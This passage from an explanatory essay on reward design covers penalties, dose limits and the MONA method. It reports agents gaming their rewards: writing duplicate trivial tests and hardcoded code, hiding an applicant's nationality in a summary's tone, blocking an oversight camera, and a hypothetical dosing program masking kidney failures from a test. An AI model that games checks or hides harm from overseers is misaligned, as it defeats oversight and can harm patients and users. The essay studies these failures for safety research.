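A penalty is reasonable for prompts, because one too many does little damage and the designer wants the algorithm to weigh the benefit against the annoyance. Zhao's warning applies to grave harms, because training can trade even a large penalty against other rewards. If losing a limb carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a heavy dose of norepinephrine adds a 1 in 200 risk of it, the expected penalty is 5 points. The reward would then favor a dose that keeps blood pressure in range for six more hours. And if the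 records contain no patient who lost a limb, the algorithm may estimate the risk as zero, and then even a million-point penalty would have no effect.

Limiting average harm is not enough either. A rule that at most 1% of patients may lose a limb would allow a policy that exposes one patient in ten to a 10% risk and the others to none. Zhao therefore suggests that treatment policies may need limits on individual actions, along with clinicians with the authority to overrule them.

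A hard limit can only forbid the doses that the hospital believes would cause kidney failure on day 10, so the hospital has to know about that harm in advance. A limit on the hourly dose would also let the program give the maximum dose every hour for three days. To prevent that, the hospital would need a second limit on the total dose, and the program would have to keep track of past treatment. If either limit is too low, a patient who needs more of the drug could die, which is one reason to let doctors overrule the limits.

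Oralytics combined its cost term with limits that kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that these limits were meant to give the trial enough statistical power, not to protect users from too many prompts. They also don't cap the number of prompts. At a probability of 0.8, a user has about a 4% chance of getting all 14 possible prompts in a week. The researchers therefore set up an alarm that emailed them if anyone received the maximum number. The lower limit could even add to the burden, because a user who was tired of prompts would still get them about a fifth of the time, however large the cost term was.

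A hospital could also combine a dose limit with a small penalty for each unit of the drug. With only the limit, a program that earns points for blood pressure may give the highest permitted dose whenever that earns another point. The penalty would give it a reason to use less, and the limit would still cap the dose if the penalty were too small.

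## Does training over a longer horizon make an agent safer?

If training ignores a harm because it comes late, designers can count more of the future by using a higher discount factor, longer episodes or later measurements. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the harm, but also a reason to influence how people will later score its behavior.

Suppose the invented hospital extends scoring to day 10, sets γ to 1 and subtracts 200 points if a blood test that day shows kidney failure. The cautious policy then earns 60 − 10 = 50 points on average and the heavy-handed one 71 − 24 = 47, so training picks the cautious one. But if the program also controls fluids, it can give a large infusion on day 9 that dilutes the blood enough to hide half of the kidney failures from the test. With the infusion, the cautious policy earns 55 points and the heavy-handed one 59, so training picks the heavy-handed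 one. Training on 72-hour episodes would not have rewarded the infusion.

Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. In *single-step* reward hacking, one bad action is enough to earn a high reward. They expect the multi-step kind to be harder to catch, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no human has seen before.

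### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, their method of one-step training guided by an overseer's approval, to prevent multi-step hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. One-step optimisation keeps only r(s, a). The agent then has no reason to set up later rewards, but it also has no reason to do anything useful that pays off later. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

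r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. Developers can cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and then train as usual.

On day 9 in the hospital, the infusion earns no immediate reward. A kidney specialist who sees no medical reason for it gives it a low score, even if she doesn't suspect that it would spoil the test. This is MONA's main advantage over fixing the reward after bad behaviour, which requires somebody to notice the behaviour first.

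MONA never adds up rewards across steps, so its approval terms don't cancel out the way the terms in potential-based shaping do. A bad forecast can therefore produce a bad policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, MONA earns at least as much as an expert if A is the future return that the expert would achieve after the action. If A is the return under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy.

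Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 concerns what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could control directly to earn more reward. An ordinary agent has this incentive for current and later states and rewards. A MONA agent has it only for the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, so it can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. A language model may have picked up long-range goals elsewhere, and they acknowledge that such a model might choose an action now that commits it to a plan later.

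### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment models work that people can't fully check, so people rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now dated language model, and it receives a programming problem in plain English. In the first step it writes ten tests, and in the second it writes code to pass them.

Another copy of the model rates each test. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The rater isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 points per character, and it counts ten times as much as the rating of the tests. The researchers measured true quality with separate tests that the agent never saw.

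They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward that the code earned later.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

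By about step 500, the ordinary agent was openly exploiting the reward. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the hidden tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did much better on them.

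The one-step objective does not fully explain why MONA's tests were thorough, because ten copies of a correct test should satisfy a rater who checks only correctness. Filan (2025) put this objection to Lindner, one of MONA's designers, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, as a human would, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

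A slight preference could be enough. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 1.0 and ten copies of an easy test 0.9. The agent's code passes 80% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the tests get this much credit:

| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

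Under MONA, the rater's preference determines which kind the agent learns to write, whereas in ordinary training the later reward outweighs that preference. If the rater had no preference, MONA would give the agent no reason to favor either kind, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write.

### Two other settings

In a loan-application task, the ordinary agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary and use it in the decision, while the MONA agent did not. In a small grid world, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera so it could score twice, while the MONA agent scored once as intended.

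The grid world also gives the most direct evidence about horizon length. As the optimisation horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so a short horizon hurts performance more when the overseer is poor. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents learned to do it only at longer horizons, but a designer would rarely know in advance how many steps a hack takes.

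The researchers also started MONA training with a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy unlearned this behavior. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training reinforces, not just by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't stop single-step failures such as flattery. In the test-writing task, agents sometimes wrote code with a separate answer for each test input. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA did not. Designers also have to keep each step small enough that one action can't do unacceptable damage.

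The method may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that at first looked like a blunder to top players. Filan thinks experts understood the move fairly quickly, and that some of the opening moves Go programs discovered would be better examples, because people had to play out several more moves to understand them. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement of each move, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

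Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and one of them commented under their blog post that little serious reward hacking was then going on. That reason has since weakened. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents as a gap in percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. The benchmark tested finished agents and did not vary how they were trained, so this is evidence about long tasks rather than long optimisation horizons.

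### Follow-up work

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents, but few people seem to have tested it since. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the language-model experiments.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid world. It confirms that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none, but these figures come from data the original team released. Its new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. One simple model predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval.

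The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with a perfect overseer. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents had trained for about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

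Other researchers have tried to prevent easy tests without shortening the horizon. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test whenever correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models. One is rewarded for writing code that passes the tests, and the other for writing valid tests that this code fails, so the model that writes the tests gains nothing by making them easy. But their method checks every test against a known correct solution, which developers lack in the situations that MONA is meant for.

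### Forecasts or outcomes?

An assistant can manipulate a rater's forecast of how a conversation will turn out, so hindsight simulation brings outcomes into the reward by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the conversation. This seems to contradict MONA, which keeps outcomes out of the reward because an agent can manipulate them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they let a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed. They describe a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

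| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good actions that she couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | She misjudges what she can't foresee |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | It may foresee a high score without noticing how the agent will get it |
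| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| The overseer uses the real outcome | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

A forecast can also reintroduce a later reward. Filan, building on an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020, pointed out that MONA fails if the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad route to it. It is safe if she foresees both, or if she does not foresee the reward. In the hospital, a forecaster might correctly predict that the infusion will lead to a normal test result without realising that the kidneys may still be failing. Lindner accepted the argument but thought that a person who imagines the steps one by one would be unlikely to foresee only the reward. He agreed that a prediction market could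 fail in this way.

In the hospital example, the heavy-handed policy earns 11 more points for blood pressure, but its extra kidney failures should lose it 200 × 0.07 = 14 points. If the reward uses the day-10 test and the program can hide a share h of the failures, the cautious policy stays ahead only if 14 × (1 − h) is more than 11, so h must be below about 21%. If the reward uses the specialist's forecasts instead, the same limit applies to the share of the harm that she fails to foresee. The hospital should therefore choose whichever approach is likely to miss the smaller share. Both shares may grow during training, because the program will tend to find infusions that hide failures from the test or doses whose harm the specialist underestimates.

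An agent is supposed to influence the outcome. The danger is that it can raise the score without improving the result.

| What the designer wants to know | Can the agent raise the score without improving the result? | Can an overseer predict the result? | Better basis for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is alive at 90 days | Hardly | Often poorly, as with the shock drug 546C88 | The outcome |
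| Whether a television has 8K resolution | Not if someone checks the product's details | Not from the chat alone | The outcome, real or simulated independently |
| Whether code works, judged by the agent's own tests | Yes, by writing easy tests | Fairly well, by reading the tests | A forecast |
| Whether a user was right to end a friendship | Yes, by reassuring her for weeks | Poorly | Neither |

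Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts, combined with other defences against single-step hacking, will be safer for future superhuman systems. That is plausible if such systems become much better at manipulating measurements than people are at judging single actions. But this argument is a weak reason to ignore deaths at 90 days in a dosing program, which has no obvious way to fake survival. In the friendship example, the developer would do better to find a measure that the assistant can't influence, or to keep the assistant from giving such advice.

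The hospital might try to combine the approaches by letting the specialist use past test results to adjust her forecasts. This would correct honest mistakes about the drug. But if patients who happened to get a large infusion had better test results, she might start approving of infusions, and the program would learn to give them after all.

### How short-sighted training acquires long-range incentives

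Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news service that predicts clicks can improve its predictions, or it can change its readers to make them easier to predict. A short-sighted learner should have no reason to change its readers, because the benefit comes later. They found that a learner can still change its inputs in this way even when the discount factor γ is 0.

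In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should still defect, and a basic learning algorithm almost always did.

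The researchers then trained many such agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but cooperation often spread, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Agents that had cooperated earlier were already benefiting from it when their performance was compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

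Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to cooperate without any outer selection. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5 if each had followed both choices equally often. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

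Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same mechanism could favour manipulation. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers a topic increased their interest in it. With outer selection, the service predicted clicks more accurately, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it shows how selection can amplify such an effect but doesn't measure the effect's size in real life.

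Their remedy was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited the next one to arrive. This cut the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in most versions of the simple tests, but did not work well in the news simulation.

Companies may create an outer layer of selection without intending to. A developer could train several assistants on ratings of single replies, which gives them an optimisation horizon of one step, and then keep the version whose users are most active after three months. That choice would favour any version that made people dependent on it, even though no reply was rewarded for doing so. A hospital could use the same method to catch late harm. It could train several dosing programs on short horizons and keep the one with the fewest deaths at 90 days, provided it treated enough patients to detect a difference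 between the programs.
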